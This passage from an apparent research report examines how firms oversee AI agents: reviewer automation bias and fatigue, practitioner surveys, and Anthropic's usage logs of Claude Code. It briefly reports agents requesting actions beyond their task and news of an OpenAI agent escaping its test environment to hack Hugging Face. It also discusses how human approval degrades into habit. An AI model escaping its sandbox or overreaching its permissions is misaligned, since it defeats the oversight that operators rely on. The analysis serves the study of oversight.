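The READY calculations treat the reviewer's success rate as fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it declines, because overseeing an AI system wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an industrial machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for its rare failures. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so its argument depends on the research behind it.

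The best of that research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

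If an insurer's reviewers caught 46% of the errors they saw, reading every claim would raise reliability from 95% to only 97.3%. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, though, because Dratsch and colleagues deliberately won the radiologists' trust before testing it, and the images were so hard that the radiologists got one rating in five wrong even with correct advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a milder result for heart traces, where clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If the insurer's reviewers caught the other three quarters of errors, reliability would reach 98.75%, which still falls just short.

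*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong recommendations from an AI pushed accuracy well below what the participants achieved without help. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is a problem for firms because those are often the answers they most want a person to check.

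Better agents may make review harder, because their errors are rarer and people are bad at spotting rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for targets that made up between 10% and 90% of the items. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one version, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items.

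Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and the share of errors its reviewers catch falls from 90% to 50% because they see errors so rarely. The rate of uncaught errors then rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though the agent makes a quarter as many errors. Nobody has measured how the share of errors caught changes as business agents become more reliable, and the real drop might be smaller. But a firm that still relies on its old estimate of its reviewers' performance after an upgrade could be badly wrong.

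Good discrimination helps here too, because it raises the share of errors in the review queue. Calculations from the READY study's published figures show that the policy for Sonnet 5 sent 111 of the second 375 cases to review, and that the agent had got 50 of those 111 wrong. A reviewer who finds mistakes in nearly half the cases has a reason to keep looking. For the claims agent with uninformative confidence, only one reviewed claim in 20 would contain a mistake.

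### Fatigue and lost skill

Approval fatigue is a separate problem that comes from the number of requests a reviewer handles. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that requires five approvals a day with one that requires 500. After 300 harmless requests, the reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous one out of habit. A stricter oversight policy can therefore make a system less safe, because each extra request takes attention away from the others. The paper tests this with a model of a tiring reviewer, not with people, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is. Records of real approvals would be better evidence.

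*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such a decline might continue. Reviewers first stop forming their own view of the task, then approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the knowledge needed to judge the work. The paper also warns that the decline can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

The evidence on lost skill is weaker than the evidence on automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors at several colonoscopy centres, which reported a risk that doctors lose skill after working with AI. The study was observational, so another change over the same period might explain the result. They also cite brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model, but these are weak evidence that a claims handler would lose the ability to judge a claim. The worry is still reasonable, because a firm whose new staff only ever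 approve an agent's decisions will eventually have no reviewers who have decided claims themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to reviewing agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for permission, often in the middle of a long plan. This explains why reviewing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't learn to do it. The studies of automation bias mostly test people in a single session with an unfamiliar tool, so they can't show how a year of practice and feedback would affect performance.

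### Ways to make review work better

Early results from efforts to improve review interfaces are disappointing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking what an agent had done. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Faster review is useful because it lets the same staff check more cases, but greater confidence without greater accuracy is a drawback.

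Mitchell and colleagues propose changing how reviewers work. Reviewers could write down their own decision before they see the agent's, which prevents them from anchoring on it. They could also rotate between tasks, regularly do some cases without AI, and judge related actions as a batch. Writing down a decision first addresses automation bias most directly, but a claims handler who decides every claim before looking at the agent's answer is doing the whole job, so the agent saves the insurer nothing on the claims under review.

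A firm can also plant known errors among the cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays. Planted errors let the firm measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, which the READY study had to assume. They can also keep reviewers vigilant by making errors less rare, but this takes much more work than measuring. If 1% of the real cases are wrong, raising the share to 10% takes ten planted errors for every 100 real cases, and in the experiment on rare targets people could still miss more than half at that level. Raising the share to 50% takes 98, which nearly doubles the reviewers' work.

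Automated reviewers don't tire, and their number can grow with the number of agents. But they can be too deferential, as people can. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that agents that had already reached the right answer sometimes abandoned it when given a false finding. They did so far more often when the finding was quoted from a radiologist than when it came from a software tool they had called. The two kinds of finding also reached the agent in different ways, so the attribution may not be the reason. An automated reviewer that reads the first agent's confident explanation might be swayed too. To avoid this, a second model can decide the claim without seeing the first model's answer, a safeguard that would cost too much with human reviewers. If the two models disagree, the claim goes to a person, but an error that both models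 make will still get through.

Most firms will want some form of review by exception, in which people see only the cases that software flags. The main weakness of this approach is its dependence on how many errors the software detects, as a simulation of SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, shows. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared a system in which people checked only flagged payments with one that also gave some unflagged payments an ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, the first system brought 17 jurisdictions to their target and the second brought 25. With perfect detection, the figures were 21 and 27. Checking some unflagged payments therefore made the result less dependent on the AI. The second system was more vulnerable when people failed to correct an error that the AI had flagged, because nobody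 checked flagged payments a second time.

### Review as volume grows

Reviewing a fixed share of cases takes more people as the number of cases grows. If the insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims a day and people spend three minutes on each of the 800 they review, the work takes 40 hours a day, or five full-time staff. At 10,000 claims a day, reviewing the same share takes 50 staff. To manage with the original five, the insurer would have to cut the review share from 80% to 8%. If the agent's confidence doesn't help identify its errors, its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.1% to allow this, and it would then almost meet the 99% target without review.

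Checking random samples avoids this problem. By the same rule of thumb as for repeated runs, 300 randomly chosen decisions without an error show that the agent errs less than 1% of the time, whether it makes 10,000 decisions or a million. This assumes that the reviewers catch every error; if they catch only half, they need to examine about 600 decisions. Sampling also leaves most errors uncorrected, so it suits payments that the insurer can afford to get wrong or can recover later.

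Software firms already change what people check as agents gain autonomy. In the levels that Jha and colleagues define for coding agents, a person first approves individual commands, then only the finished result, and at the highest level only exceptions and the policies that govern the agent. With each change, people make fewer decisions, but a mistake can spread further before anyone sees it.

Human reviewers may also become hard to justify once the agent outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106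 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the trial, the physicians used the model as an aid rather than reviewing its decisions, and written cases leave out much of medicine. Still, a manager who sees similar figures for claims processing will ask what human approval adds.

Human review of every case can last where cases are few and valuable. An insurer that settles 50 large commercial claims a day can pay experienced people to examine each one properly, because the cost is small compared with the claims. Such review is much less likely to last with thousands of small claims, because the expense grows with volume and the reviewers' attention probably declines. If single errors cost little and can be reversed, the firm will probably review only a sample and give the agent more autonomy. If one error can do serious harm, the firm has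 to limit the number of cases, restrict the agent to drafts or keep it out of the process.

A firm may also keep the approval step after it has stopped working, because a law requires it or because nobody has measured how many errors the reviewers catch. The agent then makes the decisions in practice, though its formal autonomy hasn't changed and the firm has never tested whether it was ready to make them on its own.

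## Surveys and interviews with organisations that deploy agents

A firm that has a person approve an agent's work may distrust the agent, be obeying a law, or never have reconsidered the step. An outsider can't tell which from seeing the approval, but the people who built or bought the agent are more likely to know. Several groups have asked them, and engineers and executives give rather different answers.

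Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilot projects, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They also ran a 47-question online survey of people who build agents. Of the 306 respondents, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot, and the main results cover only those 86. Respondents could skip questions, so most figures come from fewer than 86 answers.

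### How far the agents run alone

Sixty respondents gave the number of steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. About 41 (68%) said at most about ten, and about 28 (47%) said fewer than five. Even in a random sample of this size, the first figure could be off by 12 percentage points in either direction.

A short run isn't always a sign of restraint, since an agent may answer an employee's question after four database searches and have nothing left to do. Step counts also don't measure what each step can do. An agent that can pay a supplier in its second step has more autonomy, in the sense that matters to a bank, than one that reads files for 50 steps and can't change any of them.

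The interviews are better evidence that teams deliberately limit their agents' autonomy. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent worked within a structured workflow. For example, the agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each step by itself but can't change the overall goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions couldn't affect live systems, and its changes had to pass automated checks.

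### Why teams limit their agents

Interviewees gave three reasons for capping the number of steps: the problems are complex, the agent plans differently from one run to the next, and long runs keep users waiting. The waiting probably matters least, since 15 of the 20 agents could work in the background, some overnight.

Pan and colleagues also found three recurring failures in the interviews. The most common, in seven cases, was that the team couldn't test the agent properly. No public data existed for its task, so experts reviewed the output while the team built a set of test cases from scratch, which could take months. In five cases, the agent made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when it had to combine different kinds of data. In five cases, some of them already counted above, the agent had to fit into old systems with their own security and compliance rules, so the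 team cut functions or narrowed the agent's job.

The safeguards follow from these problems. One team's agent investigates outages and writes bug reports for engineers, but it has read-only access, so it can't change the live service. The same team put a layer of software between the agent and the production systems, so the agent can use only a simplified set of commands. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Three teams let agents write changes in a sandbox, where fixed rules check each change before it goes live. Agents that deal with outside customers have the tightest limits, including fixed sequences of actions, a preselected set of documents, and human approval at critical steps.

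Most of these safeguards restrict an agent's permissions rather than the length of its runs. A team could let a read-only agent take 500 steps instead of five without giving it any new power over the live service. Future surveys may therefore show much longer runs at firms that have kept the restrictions they care about most.

Some teams also use a version of the oversight policies that researchers test. A second model scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge this way also used human review.

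In the survey, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance as their top development priority, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. This seems to support a technical explanation of the limits on agents' autonomy, but most respondents build agents, and a compliance officer at the same firm might have ranked the priorities differently.

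### Whether human involvement will last

Pan and colleagues think human involvement could endure as a design principle because teams build it in deliberately, and because even agents for outside customers usually assist an expert who makes the final check. But teams could later decide to drop that check. The researchers also report that human review currently makes up for missing tests and for expert knowledge that the agent lacks, which are reasons to keep a person involved only until the tests exist or the agent improves. Stronger evidence that the practice will endure would be teams that keep the approval step even though their agents already match the staff in tests, and the study doesn't identify any.

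The sample makes it hard to generalise in either direction. The researchers recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley conference on agents, a meetup, an online course and their own networks, and started the interviews with contacts at large technology companies. People who attend conferences on agents are probably keener on autonomy than people at the average firm. But the figures include pilots, which firms tend to watch more closely than finished products. The study also leaves out agents that never reached users. If many teams tried structured workflows and failed, the 16 successful ones don't show that structure made the agents reliable.

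The models have also changed. Teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. By the following spring, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon at least seven times that of GPT-5, which came out during the study. A ten-step cap might have been sensible for the older models but too restrictive for the newer one.

A single round of interviews can't show whether teams have since raised such caps. Pan and colleagues infer that teams reduce autonomy on the way to deployment, because research prototypes run for more steps than deployed agents. But the prototypes are different agents, and some may never be meant for customers. The researchers ask readers to treat their results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. That seems right, so the 68% deserves less weight than the reasons behind it.

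One finding suggests that even temporary limits could last for some time. Teams adapt their prompts, tests and surrounding software to the behaviour of a particular model, so switching to a newer one can break a working agent. Some teams therefore keep the old model running beside the new one. As a result, a firm may be slow to benefit from a better model, and even slower to change the rules it wrote for the old one.

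### What executives say

Executives tend to blame their own organisations. For *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) surveyed 505 decision makers at large companies worldwide, nearly half of them in top management. All three work at HFS Research, an advisory firm, which ran the survey with the Indian IT services company Infosys. Their best-known result is that 60% of companies use even their most advanced agents for simple, rules-based tasks.

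The question was "What best describes the current capability of your most advanced AI agents?" The 60% combines two of the five answers. In one, chosen by 29%, the agent carries out a single task, such as sending a reminder. In the other, chosen by 31%, it "handles multi-step logic", for example by processing an invoice and routing it for approval. Neither answer mentions rules. Infosys also contrasts these tasks with autonomous decision-making, although an agent that processes invoices may make quite a few decisions. It would be as fair to report that 71% of companies have an agent that does more than a single task. The answers also don't show what companies permit agents to do, because the question was about capability.

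Daher and colleagues conclude that companies keep agents contained because they haven't settled who may delegate what, not because of model capability. But their main question on barriers couldn't have shown that capability was the problem, because the published list of answers has no option for agents making mistakes. The closest option is workforce anxiety or low trust in autonomous systems, which 27% of respondents chose. The most common answers were unready data and infrastructure (44%), cybersecurity (39%) and a shortage of skills (32%).

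Another question, which did offer mistakes as an answer, asked executives what stops them from delegating more of their own work to an agent. In response, 47% named privacy and the tracking of their behaviour, 40% worried that errors could affect customers, performance or compliance, 29% feared losing visibility or influence, and 28% wanted to keep final control. These answers are about an executive's own work, such as reports and schedules, and may not apply to a claims department. The executives who admitted they feared losing influence were unusually frank, and a better model would probably increase that fear.

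The commentary sometimes overstates the data. In the survey by Daher and colleagues, 23% of companies said they would need significant security upgrades, and 29% said they could adapt measures they already have. Daher and colleagues write that more than half acknowledge the need for a major redesign of their security, which is a service Infosys sells, but the total passes half only if both groups are counted.

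Regulation and other legal constraints rank second among the barriers for the companies most advanced with agents, but aren't in the top three for any other group. This matters for the institutional reading because it is what we would expect if companies ran into legal limits only after solving their technical problems. However, the most advanced group is 6% of the sample, or about 30 companies, so a few different answers could change the order.

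HFS Research also surveyed 545 senior executives with Genpact, another services company, and again identified organisational readiness as the bottleneck. The second survey only weakly confirms the first, because HFS Research ran both and both partners sell help with reorganising work.

### AI use and failed software releases

If instability makes firms hold AI back, the effect should show up in software, where researchers have tracked AI use and failures for several years. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals annually. TechTarget's *Google DORA* explains that the group measures throughput, which is how fast and efficiently teams deliver software, and instability, which concerns the quality and reliability of releases. Instability in DORA's sense is a property of software delivery, so it differs from an agent's operational instability, which concerns the agent's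 own behaviour.

In the 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, heavier AI use was associated with lower throughput and more instability. The survey for *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) had nearly 5,000 responses. RedMonk (2025) reports that heavier use in that survey was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

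The estimate compares people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, and those who use AI more report more instability. This doesn't show that AI causes the failures, because a team under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and break more things. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the pattern to volume, because AI produces changes faster than weak testing can catch the bad ones. If so, firms could remove much of the problem with better automated tests and quicker feedback, even with the same models.

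The size of the effect is uncertain. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that a later DORA study models the share of changes that fail rising from 5% to 6%. If a team also releases 125 changes a month instead of 100, its failures rise from five a month to 7.5. The same blog post gives a much larger figure, a 242% increase in incidents per proposed code change. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites a similar increase from the vendor Faros AI, to more than three times the earlier rate, so both figures may come from the same data.

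Instability hasn't stopped adoption, whatever its exact size. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen* reports that about 90% of DORA's 2025 respondents used AI at work. This counts against the argument from instability, but only to a limited extent. Firms can often reverse a bad software release, so they can tolerate more failures there than in payments. DORA's questions also cover all AI use, including tools that only suggest code, so firms may have used much more AI while keeping a person in charge of each change. Mittelstand Cafe also describes a March 2026 DORA analysis, which found that the time people save by writing code with AI goes into checking it.

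### Questions asked more than once

Surveys need to repeat their questions to show whether firms are loosening their limits on agents. The consultancy McKinsey asked about agents in both 2025 and 2026. Its *Agentic AI advances* reports 1,993 responses from June and July 2025. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,719 from May and June 2026, which came from 97 countries according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

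Three smaller polls also allow a comparison over time. GitKraken, which makes tools for programmers, surveyed 554 of its customers and users (ITmedia, *開発者の84％が「AIコーディングによる生産性向上」を実感*). The software company Atlassian polled developers in both years (ITPro, *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*). The survey on production changes that Plumb reported is the fourth comparison in the table.

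| What respondents reported | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Their company, with revenue above $1 billion, is scaling agents | 27% (mid-2025) | 40% (mid-2026) |
| Their company, with lower revenue, is scaling agents | 22% (mid-2025) | 22% (mid-2026) |
| They work mainly by delegating tasks to agents (developers) | 7.6% (September 2025) | 28% (June 2026) |
| AI saves them at least ten hours a week (developers) | 68% (2025) | 25% (2026) |
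| Their firm allows or plans some production changes without human review | 75% (July 2026) | 56% (August 2026) |

The first two rows measure how widely companies use agents. A company that installed the same five-step agent in ten more departments, with a person approving every result, could move from piloting to scaling without giving any agent more autonomy. Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously, but they didn't ask how many steps companies let agents take. Scaling is also still rare within any one function, with IT the highest at 12% of respondents.

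Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at 92 respondents who credit AI with a significant effect on profit. Their companies are more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions. They are also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. This supports Pan and colleagues' idea of human review as part of the design, but such rules also establish when nobody has to check, and companies may write them so that they can stop reviewing everything.

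GitKraken's question comes closest to measuring autonomy, since handing over a whole task gives an agent more freedom than asking it to complete a line of code. It's unclear whether similar developers answered both times. The same survey suggests that control and autonomy can rise together. In large companies, 47% of developers run agents throughout the working day, compared with 32% in small and medium-sized ones, but large companies are also more likely to restrict developers to approved tools.

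The time developers spend managing and correcting AI may explain some of firms' restraint in giving agents more autonomy. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that 65% of the 1,155 developers in the 2026 survey spend time correcting AI output that missed its goal, and 49% spend at least four hours a week managing AI tools. The answers are self-reported, and the apparent decline in time saved since 2025 may only mean that developers who were enthusiastic then have become better at estimating. If the decline is real, checking now takes up much of the time that AI saves, which gives firms a reason to look for faster kinds of review. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study of activity logs that also found slower review, with changes taking 49% longer to pass review and enter the codebase after firms introduced coding agents.

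The last row is the only one about permission to act without review, and its figure fell. However, the row covers only one month and mixes what firms allow with what they plan. Plans are a poor guide to what companies do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The fall also followed news that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes firms restricting agents on the assumption that something similar could happen to them. If that caused the fall, the figure may recover as firms forget the incident, or drop further if there are more incidents.

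The repeated survey questions show that agents are spreading in large companies and that developers are handing them more work. None of the questions tracks whether a bank or insurer lets the same agent take more consequential actions than it did a year earlier. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme* cites a 2026 report in which PagerDuty, a company that makes incident-response software, found that 44% of organisations require human intervention when AI fixes faults that affect customers. This figure, from operations teams, does not show whether the other 56% let AI make such repairs alone or do not use it for them at all.

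### Which reasons better models would remove

A better model would address some of the reasons practitioners give, such as mistakes on complex tasks. It might also reduce the variation between runs, although the Princeton tests found little progress there. Cost is another reason that could become less important. About one in five of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents say operating costs constrain their company's use of AI, and about one in ten say they constrain its use of agents. Cheaper models would help, unless agents cancel out the savings by doing more computation, as they have so far.

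Other reasons are temporary too, but a new model alone wouldn't remove them. After an upgrade, a claims team without test cases still has none, and an old system that provides data once a day still does so only once a day. But better coding agents could make these systems cheaper to replace. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents already say that their organisation decided against buying some software because it could build the functions itself with such agents. Better models could therefore loosen limits in claims or payments by helping IT departments replace old systems, probably with a delay of years.

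Security is harder to classify, because a better model may be harder to deceive but can also do more with the same access if someone succeeds. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data, while only 12% of Daher and colleagues' respondents are comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Practitioners quoted by Das and Aryan plan for some failures regardless of the model. Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai wants agents to carry out some actions directly, ask for confirmation before others, and have no access to a third group. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI favours several specialised agents over one with full access, so that a wrong decision does less damage. With better models, firms might move some actions from one of Verma's groups to another, but they could still have reasons to deny agents access to the most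 damaging ones.

Companies themselves have to decide who is responsible for an agent's actions. In the HFS survey, 28% of companies said that several functions had fragmented or competing responsibility for agents, and another 20% were still debating who should own the work. These institutional problems needn't last, because a company can settle them whenever its management agrees. Legal and regulatory constraints are more durable, but only 18% of respondents named them as a barrier. The share may well be higher among people who handle payments or claims, where, as Verma points out, being able to reproduce and audit a decision may matter as much as getting it right.

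The reason interviewees gave most often was a lack of proper tests, and some firms could fix that without waiting for a new model. An insurer with thousands of settled claims can test its agent on them and, if the agent does well, has grounds to stop reviewing the simplest claims. Testing is harder for a supplier of voice agents in the same study, which can't use one set of tests for all its clients because each has its own tools and local way of speaking.

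## Usage records of agents at work

Companies that sell AI agents can see how customers use them, because every request to the model passes through the seller's computers. Their logs record how long an agent worked, which tools it called and when a person stopped it. These records are more precise than survey answers, but they rarely show why a firm set a limit or whether the agent did good work.

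The most detailed published analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It uses whole sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and single tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email, from agents that customers build on Claude through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic can't reliably link those tool calls into sessions.

### How long Claude Code works alone

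A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, and only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone from hobby projects over the holidays back to narrower tasks at work. Either change could lower the figure without any user giving the agent less freedom. Similarly, a few enthusiasts with ambitious projects could have raised the figure, so it is weak evidence of how much freedom a typical firm gives its agents.

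Duration is also a crude measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same task in a shorter turn, although the user has delegated just as much. A long turn may mean that the agent is stuck. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In a 45-second turn, the agent may have completed a small request.

### Approvals and interruptions

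Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users no longer approving every action and instead watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

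The approval figures fit this explanation better than the interruption figures, which Anthropic counts per turn. If an experienced user's turns contain 1.8 times as many actions as a beginner's, the two interrupt equally often per action, and the experienced user isn't watching any more closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 7% of interruptions, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

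The comparison is also partly between different people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its analysis in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and more cautious people may have used it less or given up. To separate the effect of experience from these differences between users, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

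Manual approval doesn't always mean that somebody checked the action. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. Users may be reviewing the requests carefully and finding nearly all of them harmless, or they may be approving them out of habit and no longer reading them.

An experiment suggests that habit or inattention plays some part. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents sometimes asked to do things that went beyond their task, and participants often agreed. Those who relied on ordinary approval requests allowed 40% of these actions. Those who had written their own permission rules allowed 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as requests. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the difference between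 the groups needs confirmation.

A firm could use its own records to check whether people really review an agent's proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends looking at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how well they do on a sample of cases. For example, an insurer might report that a person approves each payout when, according to its logs, reviewers spend four seconds on each.

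### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

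Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight in sessions where users kept control of execution and about 16 where Claude controlled the planning. An agent can therefore take many steps without deciding much about the goal. The structured workflows in Pan and colleagues' interviews operate in roughly the same way, except that a firm fixes the plan in advance instead of a user supplying it during the session.

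Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users who were experts in their subject and five for novices, a difference of 140%. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that actions per instruction rose by about 9% with each step on its five-point scale of expertise, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

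The study gives one sign that agents are moving closer to live systems. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The study doesn't report whether the number of actions per instruction grew over the seven months, so it can't confirm a rise in autonomy. It also leaves out sessions without a user taking part, where agents probably have the most freedom. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

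### A million tool calls

For its February analysis, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as human approval or restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

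Claude made these classifications from the context of each call. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's labels were nearly always right when they said no person was involved, but Claude sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was. The true share with a person involved in the conversation is therefore probably below 73%. The total amount of human review could be higher, though, because some customers may review the agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

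The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic counted calls rather than completed tasks. If an agent reads nine documents and then sends an irreversible payment in every task, only 10% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes one. If Anthropic's sample consisted of ten-call tasks with at most one irreversible call each, 8% of tasks would contain one. Counting calls also inflates the share of coding, since a programming task with 200 file edits counts 200 times as much as a claims decision with a single database entry.

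Claude also scored each call from one to ten for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of one meant an error would have no consequences, and a ten meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to follow explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to work independently. Anthropic set no strict criteria for the scores in between, and it treats the scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements. It then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group.

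Few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy, partly because most actions were low-risk. If 5% of clusters were high-risk, 20% were highly autonomous, and the two were unrelated, only 1% would be both. The scarcity of such clusters therefore doesn't show that firms deliberately withhold autonomy from risky work. Averages also hide rare dangers, because a cluster in which 95 actions score one for risk and five score nine averages only 1.4. Anthropic leaves out any cluster with too few customers, so an unusual but dangerous deployment might not appear.

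Some of the scores are hard to interpret. A cluster of agents that trade cryptocurrency by themselves for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, less than the 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records on request. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it can't always recognise a test. It believes that many of the apparent data thefts, which had some of the highest scores, were security evaluations.

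Human involvement was lower on harder tasks. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and partly because experienced users bring the harder tasks. A firm can't assume that people will supervise an agent more closely when its work gets harder.

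### Testing the deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle significantly more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily across several model releases. If better models were the only cause, one would expect a jump at each release, so users seem to have given the same models more work as they learned to trust them. But better models could also produce steady growth, because people need time to discover what a new model can do, and Anthropic's seven-day average could smooth out small jumps. The curve also shows only how long the agent ran, not how well it handled the longer turns.

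Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the temporary reading, in which people supervise less as agents get better. It is poor evidence of an overhang, though, because capability and autonomy rose together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during those months.

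Anthropic also compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The 99.9th percentile of turns was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's horizons measure human time, and an agent that works seven times as fast as a person finishes a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so speed alone could explain the difference. Turns may also be shorter because few firms would leave an agent unchecked on tasks that it fails half the time.

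Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. As tasks got harder, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the company could lengthen turns by changing the training, even if its customers kept the same rules.

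If the overhang were large, people with easy access to the agents should be handing over most of their work. When Anthropic surveyed its employees, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They generally supervised and checked the rest, especially when the stakes were high. These are self-reports, and the staff may be overcautious, but they know the models well and work for the company that makes them.

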